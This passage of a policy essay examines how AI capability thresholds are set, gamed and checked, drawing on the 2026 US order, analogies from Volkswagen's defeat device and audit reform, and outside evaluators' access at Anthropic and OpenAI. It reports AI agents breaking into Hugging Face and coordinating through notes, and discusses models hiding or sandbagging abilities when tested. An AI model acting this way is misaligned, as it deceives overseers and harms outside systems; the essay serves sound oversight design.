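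When the order came out, former White House adviser David Sacks told journalists that it applied only to a meaningful step-change in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to incremental updates. The order contains no such limit. If officials apply one anyway, a developer whose models gain five tasks with each release could go from 35 to 60 in the hacking example without any single release counting as a step-change.

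### The dispute over secrecy

The government classified some of the scheme and withheld the rest. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the hacking test and its threshold are classified, and officials will share the threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The order does not classify the framework itself, which is supposed to cover confidentiality, security and the choice of trusted partners. An official told Axios that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October, Conner listed as open questions which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

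Keeping the threshold secret can discourage developers from deliberately lowering their scores, as the hacking example shows. As before, a review costs the developer $40 million, and each point missing from its score costs $2 million in lost customers. If everyone knows that the threshold is 50, a developer whose model could score 58 gains by scoring 49. Suppose instead the developer knows only that the threshold is a whole number from 40 to 60, each equally likely. Within that range, each point it gives up reduces the chance of a review by 1 in 21, which saves about $1.9 million on average. This is less than the $2 million it loses in customers, so the developer does best by scoring the full 58.

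A secret threshold would lose this advantage if a point were worth less than $1.9 million. The developer's best choice would then be to score 39, which is further from the truth than the 49 it would show under a public threshold. This would probably be the case for skill with pathogens, which few customers pay for. Developers can also narrow down a secret threshold from the agency's decisions. Once the agency has reviewed a model that scored 53 and passed over one that scored 47, any developer that hears about both knows that the threshold is between 48 and 53.

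Dean Ball objected that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, so researchers cannot know whether the model they are training is covered. In the example, a developer whose model scores 45 would put the chance of a review at 29%, even if the real threshold is 50 and the actual chance is zero. The developer can ask the government, but the technology policy analyst Neil Chilson pointed out that the order sets no deadline for an answer. Ball also suspected that the agencies wanted to hide their failure to agree on anything better than 10^26 operations, though outsiders cannot check this.

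Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's who welcomed the order, proposed handling the test questions separately from everything else and keeping them secret, so that the answers stay out of training data. Companies already publish results from tests whose contents they keep private. Hammond suggested that the NSA build a private test and let anyone submit a model to it, but he would give the main work to a civilian agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and put classified material in an annex. A spy agency's involvement in releases could make Europeans less willing to trust American models.

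Hammond's proposal answers most of Ball's objection, but open submissions would give developers a new way to game the test, by submitting one version after another until a model fell just below the threshold. The agency would need to limit the number of attempts and test a version without the refusals that customers see.

A separate problem is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that this leaves no outsider well placed to catch a mistake, and proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while government officials keep the final decision. These centres already work on classified projects and don't depend on AI developers for money. Their assessments would take extra time, which matters because the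 whole window is 30 days.

Other critics are more concerned about who has seen the rules than about the test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, while companies outside the August meetings learned about the framework from news reports. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked in September for the framework to be published. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) found smaller and open-source developers worried that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the largest firms. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune (2026), called the decision "baffling".

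The critics have the better argument about the framework, because publishing the confidentiality terms or the criteria for trusted partners would not help a model pass or fail a hacking test. Whether to publish the threshold is less clear, since hiding it deters gaming only under favourable conditions and makes planning harder for every developer. The case for keeping the test questions secret is strong and rarely disputed.

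### What a hacking test before release leaves out

The order measures only hacking ability, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or evade its developer's control, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. Anthropic's own policy had the opposite gap in April, with no threshold for hacking. Both rules covered the dangers their writers had in mind at the time.

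The trigger also depends on a planned release, but the worst incident of the summer involved no release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, partly using an unreleased model. According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers traced the behaviour to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks began to leave notes for one another. That was a month before the order and three months before the framework. Even if the framework had been finished by then, it would have given the government no access at that stage, because officials reportedly asked companies to submit models nearly ready for launch.

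Testing late makes sense because an early version of a model may show much less ability than the final one. But the company then uses the model internally for months before the test. The framework partly addresses this danger by limiting employees' access during the review and requiring detailed logs of who uses the model, though these protections start only when the company hands the model over.

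Axios also reported that the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can therefore avoid the review by releasing its weights, the only kind of release that can't be reversed. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that, according to Nolan, worry Washington most. A voluntary American scheme could not have forced Chinese developers to submit their models, but the government could still have tested the weights after release.

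The order came fairly quickly by the standards of legislation. It was signed two months after the announcement of Mythos, and the framework took two more months to finish. Anthropic chose to withhold the model for most of that period. Outsiders cannot judge whether the trigger burdens harmless models. GPT-5.6 had its broad release after a 12-day delay, which was a false alarm if the model posed no unusual danger. The 30-day period can also delay protection, because the trusted partners who would use a new model to find and repair flaws may have to wait too.

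The administration has since added demands that don't depend on the hacking test. In October its new AI task force told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By December the task force had also given leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### How quickly a threshold can change

An early or late threshold does less damage if someone can correct it soon. The five rules differ widely in who may do so.

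| Rule | Who can change the threshold | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objects | At least three months for objections, which can become six |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | The commerce secretary | No fixed period |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | A state agency, by regulation | Yearly updates from 2027 |
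| California SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | As long as a new law takes |
| US order of 2026 | The director of the NSA | No public procedure |

California's threshold is slower to change under SB 53 than it would have been under the vetoed SB 1047, which would have let an agency change it directly. Now the Department of Technology can only recommend a change, and legislators have to pass it while companies lobby them. This gives elected officials control over a decision that can cost companies a great deal, but the threshold will probably stay out of date for longer.

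A quick procedure for changing a threshold does not ensure that it will be changed. The Commission could change the 10^25 figure within months, but by April 2026 it had not committed to doing so. Changing the threshold in either direction leaves someone worse off. Raising it exempts companies whose models are no safer than before, and lowering it brings in companies that planned their training under the old figure.

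The executive orders are the easiest rules to correct but also the easiest to revoke. A president ended the 2023 order with one signature, and a later president could end the 2026 order the same way. Under the present scheme, the director of the NSA could also raise the threshold until it covered nothing, without the public finding out. A published statute takes longer to change, but anyone can see when it has stopped working.

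### Proposals from 2026

Several bills in Congress would give a federal rule a firmer legal basis. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, in July, used the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). An AI incident reporting bill published by the Office of Rep. Moran would have a cabinet secretary set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation, after consulting developers and outside experts. The secretary could correct these thresholds faster than Congress could amend a number in a statute, and the public could see the corrections.

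Other proposals base their rules on the harm a model could cause. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would give federal agencies six months to define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level, an idea borrowed from laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic's draft bill, as described in The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), would let the government block a launch that risked more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Both proposals cover more dangers than the June order, but officials would still need tests to decide which hazard level a model had reached or how likely it was to cause the harm specified in the bill.

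The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a more ambitious plan. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out four options for doing this within the United States.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. The second would require each company to spend, for example, at least 70% of its computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results it must publish. That leaves 5% for everything else, including private work on stronger models. The government would measure the leading models' abilities and adjust the percentages as those abilities changed. Because the limits would move gradually, companies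 would have no single score to stay under, but they would still gain from low scores if those led to looser limits. Lifland and colleagues would include private benchmarks to make gaming harder, and suggest that outside evaluators test companies' internal models.

Their third option limits which models a company may use to automate its own research. Ideally, the rule would cap those models' ability, but their best guess is a minimum age of perhaps nine months, counted from the end of training. A date is much easier to check than an ability. If ability rises by one unit a year, the rule keeps the models used for research three-quarters of a unit behind the newest ones. Companies would presumably argue about when training ends, since they keep adjusting models for months afterwards.

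The last option is a direct limit on risk, as judged by independent assessors. Lifland and colleagues think this would be the best option if governments could carry it out well. Their example is a limit of a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%, which is too high for a long-term standard. They concede that such assessments are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could abuse them.

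According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would let CAISI limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow, or what goes into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Compliance is harder to measure for a limit on growth than for a limit on level, because growth depends on two scores. With 100 tasks, a score near 50 has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 7. A measured gain of 10 points would then have a 95% interval from roughly −4 to 24. Reusing the same tasks would reduce the error but give developers time to prepare for them. A developer could also make its progress look slower by testing the old model thoroughly and the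 new one carelessly.

Under the draft, the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt dangerous development, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the bill's biggest problem. CAISI would need some of that time to build reliable tests, and the EU's experience with unfinished standards suggests that a much earlier date might have to be postponed.

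## Evidence from other regulated industries

No AI law has been in force long enough for anyone to count how often developers game it. Carmakers, French employers, American banks, Indian factories and an aircraft maker have worked under tests and thresholds for much longer, and researchers and official inquiries have measured what they did. The comparisons are imperfect, mainly because a regulator can usually check a car's emissions or a firm's headcount in a second way, but may have no second way to check a model's dangerous abilities.

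### Cars that recognised the test

In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, and the steering wheel hardly moves. Volkswagen wrote engine software that used the steering and other clues, such as air pressure and how long the engine had been running, to detect a test. The software ran the emission controls fully during tests and cut them back on the road. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Cleaner engines would have cost more or performed worse, buyers could not see the difference, and the chance of getting caught looked small, so Volkswagen's incentive was much like that of an AI developer that understates a capability score.

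In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found that two diesel Volkswagens that had passed laboratory tests exceeded the emissions limit on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit, had hired them to test three diesel cars with portable equipment, expecting to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones. Depending on the route, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

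The EPA took another 16 months to accuse the company publicly. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. It admitted the cheating only after the EPA and California refused to approve its 2016 diesels. The regulators didn't have to prove intent, because they could withhold approval until the company explained the gap between laboratory and road emissions. The gap alone did not prove intent, just as a higher score after training does not prove that a developer hid a model's ability.

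Carmakers also got flattering test results without any secret software. The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* series compared official fuel figures with the fuel drivers used, drawing on fuel cards, car magazines and websites where owners log their consumption. By 2016 it covered about a million European cars. Real consumption was about 9% above the official figure for cars new in 2001 and about 42% above it for those new in 2015. The official test barely changed in that time, but carmakers got better at exploiting what it allowed, for example by choosing favourable tyres and fully charging the battery beforehand.

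Average official carbon dioxide emissions fell 29%, from about 170 grams per kilometre in 2001 to about 120 in 2015. Adding the growing gap between official and real-world emissions gives roughly 185 and 170 grams, a fall of only 8%. The EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017, which narrowed the gap, but the ICCT found that the gap in Germany widened again, from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. A better test may therefore need replacing within a few years, and AI tests go out of date faster than car tests.

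An AI developer could copy Volkswagen's method by training a model to underperform whenever it seems to be tested. The road measurements that exposed Volkswagen are harder to copy. A car emits nitrogen oxides whenever its engine runs, and anyone with the right equipment can measure them without the maker's help. But a model that could hack into a power company can take part in millions of ordinary conversations without revealing that ability. It may appear only when a skilled evaluator looks hard for it or a criminal uses it.

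The fuel comparison applies better to AI, at least for abilities that people use legally. Security firms that use models to find flaws in their own systems learn what those models can do with good tools, and a regulator could compare the firms' results with the developer's score. Nobody produces a similar record of what models can do to help make pathogens.

### Firms just below a size threshold

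The number of firms normally falls smoothly as firm size rises. In France it is roughly proportional to n^−1.8, where n is the number of employees, so for every 100 firms with 49 employees there should be about 96 with 50. To detect avoidance, economists fit this curve to firms well away from a legal threshold and look for too many firms just below the threshold and too few just above it.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) applied the method to the tax records of French manufacturers. At 50 employees, a French firm had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and meet several other duties. The records show a bulge in the number of firms starting at about 46 employees, a sharp drop at 50 and a shortage of firms up to about 58. American firms show no such bulge. French firms also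 tended to stay just below the threshold. Of those with 49 employees, 12% had the same number a year later, compared with 4% of those with 47.

Beyond the shortage, the curve resumes at a lower level. Garicano and colleagues infer from this that the duties impose a cost equivalent to a 2.3% tax on wages. They estimate that the economy loses 3.4% of GDP in total, or would lose 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost.

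These estimates rely on the headcounts that firms declare in their tax returns. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the same figure from payroll records, which list every job with its start date, end date and hours. The spike at 49 disappeared. About half of firms just below the threshold declared fewer employees than their payroll showed, and above it the share rose to about 70%. Firms with 50 employees on the payroll were especially likely to leave out one, and those with 51 to leave out two, which brought both to 49.

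Errors in the payroll records could produce part of this pattern, but they would also produce a matching pattern of over-declaring, which Askenazy and colleagues did not find. If many firms really had 49 employees, errors would make some of them appear to have 50 and to have under-declared by one, and others appear to have 48 and to have over-declared by one.

The false figure had legal effects. The share of firms with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49, but hardly changed when the payroll count reached the legal threshold. The headcount declared in a tax return does not affect the tax, so inspectors give it little attention. The labour code uses a different headcount that is hard to calculate, and unions looking for firms without a council can usually see only the declared one.

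Garicano and colleagues doubted that lying could explain much of the spike, because employers who lie to the tax or social security authorities risk heavy fines and prison. They also found a fainter break at 50 in the payroll data, using a different measure. Askenazy and colleagues have stronger evidence on the spike, because they rebuilt the exact figure that firms declare. Their results also weaken the cost estimate, which assumes that firms above the threshold carry out their duties. Many of those firms did not, and firms that under-declared grew about as fast as the others.

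Size thresholds in American banking law changed how banks did business as well as what they reported. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 added duties for banks with more than $10 billion in assets, including annual stress tests and limits on card fees (Liberty Street Economics, *Fear of $10 Billion*, 2016). A second set of duties began at $50 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) found that banks clustered just below both thresholds. They had not done so before the law, and they did not cluster below other round numbers such as $20 billion or $40 billion, which is strong evidence that the rules caused the clustering. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks near the thresholds also increased their lending more slowly.

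Alvero and colleagues then calculated how costly the duties would have to be to produce that much clustering. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, they estimated about $4.2 million a year, or 0.5% of its profits. The banks' own estimates were much higher. A regulator could use the same method to check AI companies' complaints about a threshold, if there were enough companies. The result also suggests that a fairly small cost can make some firms stay below a threshold.

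When regulators moved the thresholds, the clusters of banks below them also shifted. From 2020, duties that had started at $50 billion instead started in smaller steps at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) reports that clustering eased below $50 billion, and that banks grew past that level about twice as often as before. A new cluster appeared below $100 billion, where two new kinds of duty begin, and a fainter one below $250 billion, where existing duties mostly get stricter. The weaker response at $250 billion fits the case for several triggers with small steps between them, though few banks are that large.

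The French dispute shows that an AI regulator can't tell from clustering alone whether companies changed what they did or only what they reported. If an AI company really stops at a model that solves 49 hacking tasks, the rule has kept a stronger model off the market, but if the model can solve 58 and the company hides this, the public is no safer. Payroll records could settle the question in France because firms pay social security contributions on them and face fines for errors. A cloud company's bills could provide a similar check on training compute, but capability scores have no equivalent.

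The method also needs many cases and accurate figures. The Cleveland Fed could not analyse the $700 billion threshold because only six banks were near it. Garicano and colleagues calculate that clustering becomes almost impossible to see if headcounts are typically wrong by a factor of about 1.65. Epoch AI's compute estimates from benchmark scores are less accurate than that.

### Auditors the factory does not choose

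In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit. Until 2009 each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as companies do in most industries. The state required auditors to be certified, barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could revoke their licence for a false report. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all of them.

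For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different audit system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half the factories, chosen at random, followed the new rules. Each of these got a randomly assigned auditor, whom a central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

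Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old rules. The results for smoke and dust show a cluster much like the one theory predicts at 49 hacking tasks.

| Share of readings | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' smoke and dust readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
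| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for smoke and dust. Repeat readings showed that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many factories as just inside the limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same season reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

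Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and almost all of it was at the dirtiest factories. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11.

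The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where a factory exceeded it by less than 50%. Factories slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. If the same is true of AI developers, accurate tests will change their behaviour only to the extent that the results trigger duties and penalties that do so.

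Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Auditors' reported readings rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but other things may also have changed then. The parts probably depend on one another. Auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing readings if there had been no repeat checks, and factories would still have looked for lenient auditors if auditors had not been randomly assigned. A legislature that only barred AI auditors from having a financial interest in the developer could not expect an 80% improvement.

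AI evaluators face a similar conflict if the developer picks and pays them. A central fund could pay them instead. Random assignment would be harder because few organisations can test a leading model and each needs time to learn a developer's systems, whereas Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms and hundreds of similar factories. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complex work of this kind, such as financial auditing.

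Repeat checks are easier for AI in one respect, since a developer can keep an exact copy of the model, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. But a second team is useful in Gujarat because its instruments measure the true pollution level. If a second AI evaluator uses the same weak tools as the first, or the model hides its ability from both, both evaluators will report a score of 41 for a model that could reach 58. Repeat checks would catch invented scores, but the second team needs deeper access or better elicitation than the first to catch missed threshold crossings.

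### Certification by the maker's own staff

A regulator can also delegate part of its job to the company it regulates. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from a single sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

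By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software, to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks on it were adequate. Boeing's documents had never presented the software as one complete function. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA.

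Boeing had a financial reason to keep the 737 MAX below the threshold for simulator training. Pilots would need the training if the MAX differed too much from earlier 737s, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft in that case. The final report of the House Transportation Committee (2020) describes a 2013 plan to present the flight-control software MCAS outside the company as part of an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and training. The report also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, while federal guidance assumed four. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this result and did not tell the agency.

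In 2016, after the FAA's first review, Boeing also changed the MCAS software to work at lower speeds and move part of the tail about four times as far. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. An AI developer that adds tools or further training after a test creates the same problem, and AI developers usually make such changes more often than aircraft makers do.

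A special committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation in January 2020, reporting that the FAA had followed its procedures and that the system was effective, though it recommended improvements. Airliners certified this way had a very good safety record before the MAX. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept the system but gave the FAA a say in which company employees act on its behalf and made it an offence for companies to interfere with their work. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from consumer products and energy, recommending that AI policy build on companies' expertise but have their safety claims independently verified.

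An AI regulator will have to rely on developers' staff, as the FAA relies on manufacturers' staff, because they know the product best. The Boeing 737 MAX case shows that the regulator also needs enough expertise of its own to notice what those staff leave out, and a direct way for them to report concerns to it. The FAA started from a stronger position, with detailed standards, decades of experience and the power to keep an aircraft on the ground. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets a developer choose its own capability thresholds and release a model without anyone's approval.

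Aviation regulators can also learn from failures in ways that AI regulators may not be able to. Flight recorders helped investigators connect both crashes to MCAS, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the second. If a criminal used a model to plan an attack, investigators might never find the conversation, and the developer's test could keep missing the same ability in later models.

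## What outside evaluators were given and what they could check

The FAA knew too little about MCAS because it depended on what Boeing's staff told it. An AI regulator could rely less on a company's staff by sending in its own experts or using outside evaluators who already work there. Several developers let outside evaluators in during 2026. In one case, the private evidence evaluators saw changed the conclusion about whether a company's models had crossed a threshold.

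### A threshold seen from outside and from inside

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that still fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was a speed-up factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

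METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anyone who read only the public report would have concluded that Anthropic had ruled this out.

METR wrote the review during a longer assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had about 2.5 full-time-equivalent staff inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of general ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave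 results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

The threshold of 2 lies well inside these ranges, so after eleven weeks of access, METR was in much the same position as an evaluator with a score of 46 and a threshold of 50. Whether the threshold has been crossed can also depend on whether it counts only AI's contribution. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, so if the pace has exactly doubled, AI's contribution alone would bring the factor to only 1.8, below the threshold.

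METR published its findings on November 5, 16 weeks after the date of the models it reviewed. A company moving at twice its old pace makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 32 weeks. The public had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions freely and list what it had to leave out. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator might have read it differently, but outsiders can't check whether that is the case.

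### What each kind of access can settle

Outside evaluators can get six main kinds of access, from an ordinary customer's account to interviews with staff. Each helps answer only some questions about a threshold.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Does the released model help with a dangerous request despite its safeguards? | What could the model do without them? |
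| Early use without safeguards | Does the model pass the threshold on this test before launch? | If it fails, is that the limit of its ability? |
| Internal activations | Does the model's internal activity resemble its activity when it is dishonest? | Is it hiding an ability, or does it have a harmless quirk? |
| Permission to train | Does a little training bring out a higher score? | Did anyone hide the ability on purpose? |
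| Training records | Did the developer reward the model for failing certain tasks? | What happened in runs that the evaluator did not see? |
| Staff interviews | Why did the company choose this test, and which others did it try? | Are the answers true and complete? |

Public access lets anyone repeat a test on each new release, but not examine unreleased models or the company's own figures. The think tank IFP reports that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI progress as of August 2026, while Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a steeper trend beginning with its Mythos models. The results may differ simply because the tests were different. METR could look into such discrepancies because it had Anthropic's internal data.

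Early access helps only if evaluators have enough time to test. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of hacking, deception, laboratory planning and long autonomous work. But TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports METR's complaint that it had less time with o3 than with an earlier model. METR expected that more elicitation would have raised the scores. A hurried test is therefore weak evidence that a model is below a threshold, though it can still show that a model has crossed one.

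Some dangerous models are not released to the public for months, if ever. In an exercise from February 16 to March 16, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the risk that AI agents inside these companies act against their developers' intentions. The terms allowed a company to withdraw without public notice, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left.

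Training the models was the most effective way to expose hidden ability in the 2025 auditing game, but that year's agreements with outside evaluators are vague about whether they may do it. OpenAI's published list of what its assessors may receive includes saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. The list is not exhaustive, and METR may run elicitation experiments at OpenAI, which could include some training. A regulator that wanted to use training to test every model near a threshold would do better to write the permission into its rules.

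Training records can provide evidence of a developer's intent, which a higher score after training cannot. If a developer had rewarded its model for failing hacking tasks, the training data would probably show it. But the records may have gaps. METR's *Updates* note that in October 2026 METR reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents. The developer may also choose which training run the evaluator sees, and a developer with something to hide would withhold the run that revealed it.

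Interviews and written questions are useful for checking an argument. For a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated R&D did not adequately support its claim about catastrophic risk. METR's review improved the company's reasoning, which a test score could not have done. Anthropic prepared changes, which METR took into account in an updated review.

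### The agreements of 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access close to that of an employee. METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to this description. OpenAI's four assessors also work on its premises, but within narrower limits.

| Evaluator | Company | Staff and duration | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risk assessments | Anthropic may require some redactions but has no veto |
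| METR | OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; then its monitoring | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether the company would notice | Two reports, with the same limits and a further rule on what employees say |
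| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Same limits, and nothing on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | – | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. Its evaluators other than METR, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish. Boero, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, and it provides the team's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees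 Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. The company announced its programme two months later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Safety researchers told NPR, for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that the programme fell far short of the promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thinks OpenAI chose credible partners and deserves some credit for acting voluntarily, but that the programme does not keep Altman's promise.

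The difference in access would matter if, in the hacking example, the developer reported a score of 41 from a test without tools and left the 58 from a fuller test in an internal folder. An evaluator with an employee's access could find the second result in the company's files. Transluce has to ask for anything beyond the agreed material, and OpenAI decides whether to hand it over. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which makes a refusal embarrassing, but it can't request the results of a test it doesn't know about.

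Transluce will study at least one internal-only model but is not allowed to publish anything about it. This is a serious limit for thresholds such as automated research, where the danger begins before release. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also appeal to the committee over access or redactions. The committee may act on the findings, but a regulator would need a legal right to see them too.

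Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake, but it may also keep private a true statement that the company dislikes. OpenAI is not allowed to demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such disclosures "meta-transparency" and treats the right to make them as essential.

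The US government's testing also relies on agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the government's testing centre, now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The June 2026 order added an offer of up to 30 days' early access. Both arrangements are voluntary, so a developer could withhold the model that a regulator most needs to see.

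### What the law can compel

The EU has the strongest legal power to inspect a developer. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access or gives misleading answers.

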